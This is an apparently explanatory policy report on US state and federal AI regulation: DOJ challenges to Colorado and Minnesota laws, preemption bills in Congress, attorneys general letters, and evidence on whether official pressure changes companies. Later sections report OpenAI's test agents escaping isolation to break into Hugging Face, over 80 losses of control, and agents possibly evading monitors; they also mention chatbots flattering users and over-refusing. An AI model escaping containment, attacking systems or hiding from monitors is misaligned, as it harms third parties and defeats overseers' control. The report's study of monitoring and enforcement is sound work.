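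The Justice Department (2026) based its case against Colorado's AI Act on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, not on preemption, probably because there was no federal AI statute to rely on. According to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), the department alleged that the law forced developers to discriminate by making them prevent unintended differences in how their products affect racial groups or the sexes. It also alleged that the law let developers discriminate on purpose to promote diversity.

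The complaint about diversity is easier to win, since the Supreme Court has become hostile to racial preferences. If a court accepted the other complaint, it would also cast doubt on federal employment law, which has long restricted hiring tests that exclude one group without a good business reason. Neither complaint would help a developer against a safety law such as SB 53, which has nothing to do with race or sex.

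No judge appears to have ruled on these arguments. xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado jointly asked to suspend the case's deadlines because legislators might change the law. A magistrate judge then shielded companies from investigation and penalties for any violation committed up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. Legislators repealed the act in May and dropped the duty of care that the department had challenged.

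Colorado's replacement of its AI act is the administration's best claim to have changed a state AI law, but the state's legislators were already unhappy with the act and had postponed it in 2025, months before Trump signed the order. AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) presents the replacement as an answer to the concerns xAI raised in its lawsuit. The lawsuit may have sped up the change, but legislators probably would have rewritten the act anyway.

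In August 2026, the Justice Department filed in support of xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that add realistic nudity to pictures of people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The ban carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued Attorney General Keith Ellison on July 27, five days before the ban took effect, and argued that it violated the First Amendment. The department filed a statement of interest (Raw Story, 2026, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*), which let it give the court its views without becoming a party.

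The judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on image "nudification". AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains that xAI had waited about three months after the law passed, which suggested it faced no urgent harm. The judge also found "without hesitation" that the balance of harms favored the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*.

But the judge did not decide whether the ban is constitutional, and xAI appealed on September 4, the day of the ruling. The appeal appears to have been still undecided in early December, and Minnesota can enforce the ban unless a court decides otherwise. A company that sued more promptly than xAI did might do better, so other states can take only limited reassurance from the decision.

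The Justice Department's filing in Minnesota also undercuts the order's promise that a national framework would protect children, because people use nudification tools on photographs of children as well as adults. The department could say that it objects to how Minnesota wrote the ban and not to the goal, but it still opposed a state that wanted federal help against these tools.

### Would the bills in Congress leave attorneys general their main tool?

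Most of the recent bills would cover less ground than the 2025 moratorium.

| Proposal | What states would lose | Would general consumer-protection law survive? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | Most power to regulate AI, for ten years in the House version | Possibly, if the state treated AI like comparable products | Removed by the Senate, 99–1 |
| Great American AI Act (House draft, June 2026) | Laws that specifically regulate how developers build models, for three years | Yes | Its sponsors turned the frontier-model rules into a separate bill |
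| FRONTIER Act (House bill, July 2026) | Power to add duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks | Yes, by a published summary of the July version | Under revision; apparently no floor vote |
| Senate draft (reported September 2026) | "State AI laws", with no public definition | Unclear | Apparently no public text |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June. It would bar states for three years from enforcing any law that "specifically regulates" the development of an AI model. The draft exempts laws of general applicability and rules on how companies offer or use AI after release. A state attorney general could therefore still sue a company for deceiving users about a flattering chatbot, but the legislature could not tell developers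 how to train flattery out of the model.

Some laws would be hard to classify. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a rule about offering chatbots to the public would be easier to preserve than one that required companies to change how they train or test a model before release. Lawsuits could raise the same question. If California won its nuisance case and a judge ordered OpenAI to isolate its hacking tests, the company might argue that the state was regulating development through the court. California would have the better argument, because the draft preserves general law and public nuisance law is very general.

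The bipartisan AI draft would replace the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois with a similar federal one. In a document quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office describes the replaced laws as "federalized". California would also lose its requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data and part of a law on marking AI-generated content.

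The federal version would be stronger in one respect, because companies would have to report a critical safety incident even if it caused no actual harm. It might therefore have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which California's law probably didn't. But it leaves out deception of the developer, the part of California's definition that fit the break-in most closely.

The federal draft could also raise penalties. Each day of a violation would count separately, so a company that broke the rules for 30 days could owe up to $30 million. SB 53 allows $1 million per violation and doesn't specify how to count a continuing violation. The draft would let state attorneys general seek injunctions, an option SB 53 doesn't offer when a developer ignores its own safety plan.

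The draft would also have the Commerce Department study how government officials pressure AI companies over what their models produce. Its review of the law would focus on federal agencies, so it might miss letters like the one Missouri sent about Trump's ranking.

Industry, labor and civil society groups objected to the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The sponsors then moved the rules for advanced models into a narrower bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is dated July 22, the day after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and one sponsor cited the break-in as a reason to pass the bill.

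The FRONTIER Act would bar states from creating new duties for AI developers on outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risks, according to PRIA, a service that summarizes legislation. States could still enforce general laws. If the bill bars only new duties, California might keep SB 53 as it stands but be unable to widen the definition of an incident, a change critics have urged since the break-in. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised the bill's "narrower preemption" in a statement collected by Capitol Releases.

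According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), House committees had approved eleven AI bills by September 17, apparently including this one, but none had reached the floor. On November 19, Trahan published a section-by-section summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, Targeted News Service reported. It is unclear whether the new version would let states keep stronger laws. The sponsors have little time, because any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January has to start again in the next one.

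Senators have been negotiating a more ambitious bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that negotiators want developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Under their proposal, the government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. No state frontier law in force gives officials the power to block a model's release. Cruz, Republican leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar are running the talks.

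The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, but the negotiators had published no text by mid-September. If the bill overrides only laws that "specifically regulate" advanced models, consumer-protection suits should be safe. If it overrides every law "relating to" AI safety, companies will cite *Morales*, and a judge could dismiss an attorney general's suit over a safety claim without considering whether the claim was false.

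### What are federal agencies doing alongside the states?

The FTC enforces a federal ban on deception that has covered much the same conduct as the states' laws for decades. In September 2025, the agency sent orders about chatbots and children to seven companies, including Character Technologies, OpenAI and Meta. It can use such orders to study an industry without first accusing anyone of breaking the law.

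States often have stronger remedies for deception than the FTC does. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive act unless the company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order, but many state attorneys general can seek penalties the first time. So a company that settles with the FTC may still face a costly state case over the same statements.

The White House has relied mostly on promises from AI companies. In June 2026, Trump set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. On September 29, AI companies signed a voluntary accord with him. Reuters reported in December that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

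A voluntary accord doesn't preempt state law, and it could even help the states. If a company falsely tells the public that it has hired an independent auditor, a state attorney general can call that statement deceptive under ordinary consumer law, even though the federal government would have no statute to enforce.

State and federal offices can share evidence, although there is no public sign that they have done so over OpenAI's break-ins. Federal law lets the FTC give confidential investigative files to a state agency that promises to keep them secret and use them only for law enforcement. The states and the FTC also pool consumer complaints in a database. Whether a state can give evidence to the FTC depends on that state's confidentiality rules. If the offices aren't sharing, OpenAI's lawyers may be the only people who know what the company has told each office.

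### The case for one national rule

A dangerous model is a national problem whatever state its developer is in. Obernolte and Trahan wrote in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government) that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines". The federal government has nuclear and intelligence specialists who can test whether a model would help someone build a weapon, while some state attorneys general have only a few consumer lawyers.

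Florida has asked a county judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models. Such an order would affect users in every state and perhaps the country's defenses against foreign hackers. It would be better for a federal agency with access to classified tests to make this decision, and for the company to be able to appeal it.

Trump makes a different argument in his order, that fifty sets of rules are especially hard on start-ups. This is a fair complaint about hiring or chatbot laws that apply to small businesses, but it hardly applies to the frontier laws, whose main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

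According to Khan's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI prefers "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. This would give the company a single, familiar set of rules. But *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that only the modest state bills became law, and that these mirror what the industry was already doing. If Congress copied those laws and barred anything stronger, developers would gain protection from future state laws without having to change much.

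### The case for keeping state enforcement

Forty attorneys general from both parties signed a joint letter to Congress against the moratorium in May 2025. When congressional leaders considered reviving the idea that November, 36 signed another, the minimum for using the National Association of Attorneys General's letterhead. They argued that states were already dealing with deepfakes, scams and chatbots that harm children, and that Congress should not stop them without offering a replacement. Attorneys general have an interest in defending their own powers, but a striking number of Republicans among them opposed a policy their own party's leaders wanted.

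Congress's record supports the opponents of preemption. It has debated preemption since 2025 without passing a law on frontier AI, while California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the June draft would turn today's floor for state AI laws into a national ceiling. Such a limit does the most damage when a law turns out to have a gap. California's definition of an incident proved to have one within a year, and the June draft would have barred every state from closing it for three years.

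State enforcement also provides a backup when the federal government doesn't want to enforce AI law. If only federal officials could enforce it, a company would need to win over just one administration. A president can replace the US attorney general, and a new administration may drop cases its predecessor brought. The current Justice Department took xAI's side against Minnesota while state attorneys general were investigating or suing AI companies.

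The argument for national rules is mostly about who should decide how safe a model has to be. It conflicts less than it seems to with the argument for state enforcement, which is mostly about who should act when a company breaks a rule.

### Can states enforce a federal standard?

Congress has already separated writing rules from enforcing them in children's privacy. Under COPPA, the 1998 law that Florida cites against OpenAI, the FTC writes one detailed national rule on collecting young children's data. A state attorney general can sue a company in federal court for breaking that rule and ask for an injunction and compensation for the state's residents.

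The law also keeps state and federal enforcement from conflicting. A state normally has to notify the FTC before suing and send it a copy of the complaint, and the FTC may join the case. If the FTC has already sued, a state can't bring its own COPPA suit against the same company over the same violations until that case ends. In 2019 the FTC and New York's attorney general acted together against Google over data YouTube had collected from children. Google paid $170 million, including $34 million to New York.

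The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) preempts state laws that are "inconsistent" with it, but states still use their own statutes. In *Jones v. Google* (2023), the Ninth Circuit let families bring state claims over conduct that also violated COPPA, because a state law that forbids the same conduct is not inconsistent with it. Florida relies on similar reasoning in its suit against OpenAI, and by staying in state court it avoids the federal route Congress designed.

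Letting states enforce a federal safety standard would also help states that have no frontier law. Alabama currently has to investigate OpenAI's hacking test under a statute about deceptive trade practices. Under a federal standard, it could instead ask a judge whether OpenAI had followed its published safety plan, and every developer would still have one rule to follow.

The June draft moves in this direction by letting state attorneys general seek injunctions. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but considers it worse than nothing as written because it preempts too much state law. Congress could address this by treating the federal standard as a minimum, as it does with medical privacy, where states may pass stricter laws and their attorneys general can also enforce the federal one. Developers would object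 that stricter state laws bring back the patchwork. Congress could compromise by letting states add reporting duties, which are easy to combine, while the federal government decides whether a model is safe to release.

The details of enforcement would matter as much as the standard itself. Under a rule like COPPA's, an administration friendly to a developer could file a weak case against it and block every state from bringing its own until the federal case settled. A short time limit on that block would make this harder.

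## Does the pressure change how companies and their models behave?

Officials have probably changed what several AI companies do, but there is no good evidence that the pressure has made a model behave better. The clearest results are signed promises and closed websites. Companies have also added links, age limits and image restrictions around the time officials complained, but they were usually facing bad press or lawsuits too. Nobody appears to have run the same test on a model before and after an official's request.

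### Why would a company obey a request it could refuse?

Refusing can cost more than complying, even for a company that expects to win in court. Suppose a chatbot maker could add a warning screen for $2 million. If it refuses, there is a 10% chance that a state will sue, and the suit would cost it $50 million in legal fees, staff time and lost business. The expected cost of refusing is $5 million, so the company adds the warning. A company preparing to sell shares has another reason to comply, because it may have to tell investors about a serious investigation. Some companies also hope that a voluntary change will persuade legislators to drop a stricter bill.

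Executives care about their reputations for more than financial reasons. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes interviews with executives of large corporations that had been publicly accused of wrongdoing. Serious financial damage was not widespread, but the executives cared deeply about the bad publicity. This helps explain why a software company may respond to a secretary of state who has no power over it.

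In *Agency Threats* (2011), the law professor Tim Wu gives the best-known defense of official threats, arguing that they suit industries that are changing quickly and where the facts are unclear. Chatbots are a good example of such an industry. A regulator that writes a rule too early may lock in a mistake, while one that waits lets companies settle their practices without public input. A warning letter or a pointed speech is a middle option. Wu finds threats much harder to justify in settled industries.

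Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, replies that regulators have alternatives to threats, such as investigating or holding workshops. He also argues that a threat strong enough to change a company's conduct does harm when the regulator is wrong, and that regulators are most likely to be wrong about an industry they don't yet understand. In one of his examples, the head of the Federal Communications Commission told broadband companies in 2004 to respect four "Internet Freedoms". The agency later investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls. Within a month, the company signed a consent decree and paid $15,000, although courts later found that the agency lacked authority for rules of this kind.

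Brito is right that officials should find out the facts first when they can. But a secretary of state can't subpoena a chatbot maker or write rules for one, so a letter may be the only tool available. The risk of a mistake is also smaller when officials ask for a correct ballot deadline than when they ask for a new way of training models.

Ayres and Braithwaite explain why the same letter works better from an attorney general. They picture enforcement as a pyramid, with persuasion at the bottom, warnings and civil penalties above it, and the loss of a license at the top. The regulator starts with persuasion, escalates if the company doesn't cooperate, and moves back down if it does. Companies that care only about profit will exploit a regulator who relies on persuasion alone, while constant punishment alienates those that would have obeyed anyway. Braithwaite, in *Responsive regulation*,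 adds that a company is more willing to cooperate at the persuasion stage when it can see that the regulator is able to escalate. Alabama escalated quickly in 2026, issuing its subpoena to OpenAI 17 days after the joint letter.

*Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) points out that starting gently may be wrong when the risk is catastrophic. If a company were about to release a model that could shut down hospitals, an official shouldn't begin with a polite request. The paper also notes that competition often drives companies more than regulators do. As a possible example, Florida alleges in its complaint that OpenAI cut short its safety testing of GPT-4o to launch a day before Google.

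*The Privacy Policymaking of State Attorneys General* (Citron, 2016) offers the most direct evidence on state officials. Citron obtained records from 42 states, interviewed attorneys general and their staff, and concluded that warning letters routinely change what companies do without further action. In one campaign, California wrote to 100 companies whose mobile apps had no privacy policy, giving them 30 days to comply or risk penalties of $2,500 per download. Attorney General Kamala Harris also asked United Airlines on Twitter where its app's policy was, and United posted one within a day. Delta did not respond to its letter, so California sued.

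California lost its suit against Delta in 2016, when a state appeals court held that federal airline law barred it. The threat that may have prompted United to act within a day therefore probably had no legal force against an airline. This supports Citron's view that warnings work, and also Brito's worry that they work whether or not the law supports them.

Citron also explains that one state can change a product nationwide, because companies often find it cheaper to follow the strictest state's terms everywhere than to run several versions. Settlement terms can spread in a similar way. *Settling Data Protection Law* (Dishman, 2021) describes how reforms in the Federal Trade Commission's settlements become "de facto regulations" for companies across the country.

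Citron mainly criticizes attorneys general for relying too much on weak agreements. If a company breaks a typical assurance of voluntary compliance, it pays nothing until the state sues and wins, so the assurance may turn out to be a "paper tiger". In one case, New York promised to seek more than $20 million from a spammer and settled for $50,000. The spammer laughed that this wouldn't "change his business practices at all". Citron recommends automatic penalties and independent audits that go directly to the state. Much of her evidence that letters work comes from the offices that send them, which weakens it.

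### What changed in each case

| Case | What officials wanted | What changed | How long it took | What else could explain it | Did anyone test the result? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's ballot deadlines, 2024 | A link to CanIVote.org | X added a link to Vote.gov | 16 days | Press coverage | Not the link; in a 2026 test, 66% of Grok's English answers were accurate and complete | Unclear; the notice covered only the 2024 elections |
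| Texas and Pieces, 2024 | Honest accuracy claims | Pieces promised to explain its figures or hire an auditor | Unclear | Little; Pieces signed terms with the state | No public test | Until 2029, unless Texas ends it early |
| San Francisco's "nudify" sites, 2024–26 | Closure | Eleven sites closed or became unavailable in California | Ten months for the first ten | Little; the city sued their owners | Anyone can check whether a site loads | Owners can reopen under new names |
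| OpenAI's restructuring, 2024–25 | Protection for the charity's mission | The nonprofit kept control, and its committee can stop a release | About a year | Musk's lawsuit and a petition from nonprofits | No outside test; the committee's chair testified about two delays | Still in force |
| First letter to chatbot makers, August 2025 | No harm to children | Meta, OpenAI and Character Technologies added limits for teenagers | Days to three months | News reports, family lawsuits and a federal inquiry | Common Sense Media found faults in OpenAI's 2026 version for teenagers | Unclear |
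| Second letter, December 2025 | Sixteen safeguards | No company publicly accepted the list | The deadline passed in January 2026 | Not applicable | No | Not applicable |
| Grok's sexual images, January 2026 | An end to such images without consent | xAI limited image editing | It acted two days before California's demand | Pressure from authorities worldwide | Baltimore alleges that a separate app kept much the same features | Disputed |
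| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | Saved records and a halt to some hacking tests | OpenAI tightened isolation and monitoring, but announced no halt | About three weeks | OpenAI had already admitted the need | No state has published a test | Unclear |
| New York City's hiring law, from 2023 | Yearly bias audits | Few employers published one | Few had by 2024 | Vendors' wish to reassure customers | Yes, students and the state comptroller checked | The city has promised better enforcement |
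| Lawsuits by Florida, California and Baltimore, 2026 | Court orders to change products or testing | No order yet | Pending | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The officials' influence is clearest with Pieces, OpenAI's restructuring and the San Francisco websites, because each case involved signed terms or a lawsuit against the people responsible. Pieces changed its advertising promises, OpenAI changed its governance and the websites closed, but none of these changes required a model to give better answers.

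The fastest changes were mostly easy ones, such as adding a link or limiting who could edit images, so their speed is weak evidence that officials had much power over the company.

The public record may also miss some successes. A company that fixes a problem after a phone call has little reason to announce it, and staff told Citron that some confidential agreements had led companies to comply voluntarily. But officials have reason to publicize changes they can take credit for and to keep quiet about letters that companies ignored.

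### How could anyone tell who caused a change?

The order of events can rule out a cause but rarely proves one. xAI limited its image generation before California made its demand, so the demand can't have caused those limits. The first letter to chatbot makers and the lawsuit over the California teenager's death came one day apart, so the timing of OpenAI's parental controls can't show which mattered more.

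A company's internal documents would be the best evidence of whether pressure from officials changed its behavior. Suppose the company adds an age check after officials send it a letter. The letter didn't inspire the age check if the company had already planned it. But if executives had rejected the plan in June and approved it the week after the letter arrived, citing the risk of a subpoena, the officials would deserve much of the credit. These records would still need careful reading, because an employee who has wanted a safeguard for months may cite a letter just to win the argument.

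Repeated tests would show whether the model had changed. A researcher could run the same 1,000 scripted conversations through the public app every week and count how often the chatbot endorses a delusion. Suppose the rate fell from 30% to 20% in the week after a letter from attorneys general. Chance would rarely produce a change of more than about four points, so something in the product had probably changed. The tests would date the improvement to within a week, but they wouldn't show whether the company was reacting to the attorneys general, reporters or a grieving family's lawyer.

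Comparing recipients with similar companies that attorneys general hadn't written to can help with that problem. If the failure rate fell by 12 points among recipients and by six points among the other companies, the letter's own effect might be about six points, since news coverage would have affected both groups. Snap could serve as a comparison because it received neither of the 2025 letters.

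Comparing companies that received the letter with those that didn't could misjudge its effect in either direction. Companies that didn't receive it, such as Snap, might still make changes to avoid receiving the next one, which would make the letter look less effective than it was. But officials tend to write to companies that have just had a scandal, and those companies would probably have improved anyway, which would make it look more effective. With only thirteen recipients, one unusual company could also distort the result.

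Officials could produce better evidence by randomizing when companies receive warning letters. An attorney general with 100 letters to send, as California had in its app campaign, could send 50 to companies picked at random and the rest a month later. If the first group fixed the problem sooner, the letters would be the most likely reason. The delay would be reasonable for a missing privacy notice but wrong for chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves, because the state would be holding back a warning it thought urgent.

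Officials' influence is also easier to trace when they ask for something unusual. If a state asks for a warning in particular words and the company adopts those words, coincidence is unlikely. The same is true if a company adds an age check only in the states that demanded one. Influence is much harder to trace when the request is vague, such as a call for "reasonable and appropriate" safety tests.

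Even good evidence that officials influenced a company wouldn't prove that the public benefited. Brito objects that Wu's only test of whether a threat "worked" is whether the company changed its behavior. A chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide at all would satisfy some officials, but it might turn away a teenager who would have accepted a crisis line's number. A useful test would have to count both harmful answers and harmful refusals.

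### Do the states have enough technical staff?

Most attorneys general probably have too few technical staff to examine a frontier model by themselves. The best figures, from Citron, are about ten years old. Connecticut, a leader on privacy, had two full-time lawyers and three part-time staff in its privacy division. New York's internet bureau had six lawyers and one data security technologist. Georgia, New Hampshire and Utah reported no privacy enforcement in the previous five years, though all three later signed the first letter to chatbot makers. It is unclear how many AI specialists the offices employ now.

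Settlements bring in some money for expertise, but often not much per state. In 2013, Google paid $7 million to 38 states and the District of Columbia after its Street View cars collected data from private wireless networks. An equal split would have given each about $180,000, perhaps enough to employ one experienced engineer for a year. An earlier settlement, with the retailer TJX, paid to train 44 lawyers from offices around the country in privacy. Trained lawyers can ask better questions about a model, but they still need someone who can read the test logs.

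Universities can help states test chatbots. Vermont kept a computer science professor on retainer and worked with a local university to offer businesses free security tests. A similar arrangement could pay for weekly chatbot tests, which need a careful researcher more than a large budget. New York's attorney general has already run a simple test of how chatbots answer questions about elections.

Braithwaite proposes "networked escalation" for poor countries, whose regulators struggle to take on powerful corporations alone. Small states are in a similar position when they face OpenAI or Google. They can join a larger state's investigation, use a nonprofit's test results, or pass a complaint to a federal agency. But offices that rely on partners instead of collecting their own evidence can end up depending on a single source. Most of the examples of harm to children in the December 2025 letter,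 for instance, came from one advocacy group's report.

### Does party matter?

Party seems to matter less when the subject is children. Twenty-four Republican and 18 Democratic state officials signed the August 2025 letter, as did officials from two territories, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's list and the officials' party affiliations. The letter went to Elon Musk's xAI as well as to companies with fewer Republican allies. Officials from both parties also led the December letter.

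The attorneys general of Alabama, Kansas, Montana and Texas were the only Republican state attorneys general who did not sign the August 2025 letter about children. A year later, all four signed the all-Republican letter about OpenAI's break-in, along with eleven who had signed the 2025 letter. The four may have stayed out in 2025 for organizational reasons, because Alabama, Montana and Texas had already left NAAG, which sent that letter.

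Officials from both parties had similar concerns about the break-in, though they responded differently. Republicans wrote the joint letter, while Democrats in California and Delaware investigated. OpenAI therefore can't expect the issue to disappear if one party loses some elections. Only Missouri made a demand about Trump's ranking, and that demand concerned a chatbot's opinion of a politician. A company has more reason to resist a demand like that, or to wait for the official to leave.

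Citron found that privacy enforcement also crossed party lines. Most of the leading states had Democratic attorneys general, but Texas and Indiana were among the leaders too. She was more worried about lobbying, and cites a 2014 New York Times investigation that described lawyers and lobbyists using campaign contributions and corporate-sponsored conferences to persuade attorneys general to drop cases. She argues that a company is unlikely to win over all fifty. That is more reassuring for consumer-protection law, which every state can enforce, than for California's SB 53, which only California's attorney general can enforce.

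### A campaign with a number attached

When the electronics chain RadioShack went bankrupt in 2015, it tried to sell its customers' data, although its privacy policy had promised not to. Texas objected, and 37 other states joined it. According to Citron, RadioShack agreed to delete most of what it held, such as customers' birth dates, phone numbers and Social Security numbers. The number of data points for sale per customer fell from 170 to seven.

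This case is also unusually good evidence that the states made a difference. The Federal Trade Commission had asked for less than the final deal required: either the buyer would follow RadioShack's privacy policy, or customers would have to consent before their data was transferred. The difference shows roughly what the attorneys general added.

Of the AI cases, only OpenAI's restructuring gave officials leverage similar to what the states had over RadioShack. RadioShack needed a judge's approval to sell its assets, so the states had a place to object and a deadline that hurt the company more than them. As a bankrupt retailer, it also had little future business to protect by fighting, while a chatbot maker may be defending its main product.

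The result was also easier to measure. Anyone with RadioShack's sale documents could count the seven remaining data points, and destroying data is permanent. By contrast, a model that stops flattering users in March may start again after an update in April. Still, the count measures how much data RadioShack could sell, not whether its customers suffered less fraud.

### Which behavior can outsiders see?

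Outsiders can check most of what a chatbot shows an ordinary user. They can ask Grok for a ballot deadline, look for a warning on the screen, or register as a 13-year-old and try to start a sexual conversation. They can repeat these tests after every update without the company's permission, though its terms of use may forbid some of them. The law also limits testing, since a researcher who tests whether an image model produces sexual pictures of children could commit a crime if the model generates them.

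Outsiders can only partly observe flattery and delusion in a chatbot's answers. They can test what the model is capable of with scripted conversations, but they would need the company's logs to learn how often real people get such answers, or whether the worst conversations involve children. They also can't tell from the answers whether the company meant the chatbot to flatter.

Conduct in internal testing is the hardest to observe. The Iowa Attorney General's Office and the other signers wrote that OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents only after Hugging Face had reported it to the FBI. Hugging Face could see more than 17,000 hostile actions on its systems but not who was behind them. If the agents had escaped without attacking anyone who was monitoring for intrusions, the public might never have learned of the escape.

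Baldwin and Black describe a similar problem in British fishing. Inspectors could check only a small share of boats and landings, so the quota system depended on crews to report their own catches, and many underreported. Nobody could tell how many violations went undetected, so it was almost impossible to judge whether enforcement was working. California has much the same problem with OpenAI, because the state's count of more than 80 losses of control came from the company itself and can include only the incidents it noticed.

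A fall in the number of reported incidents would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that OpenAI's new isolation and monitoring measures are working or that its agents have become better at avoiding detection. Officials could learn more by having an independent tester try to break out of the test environment and checking whether OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm. The tester would need OpenAI to grant access or a court to order it.
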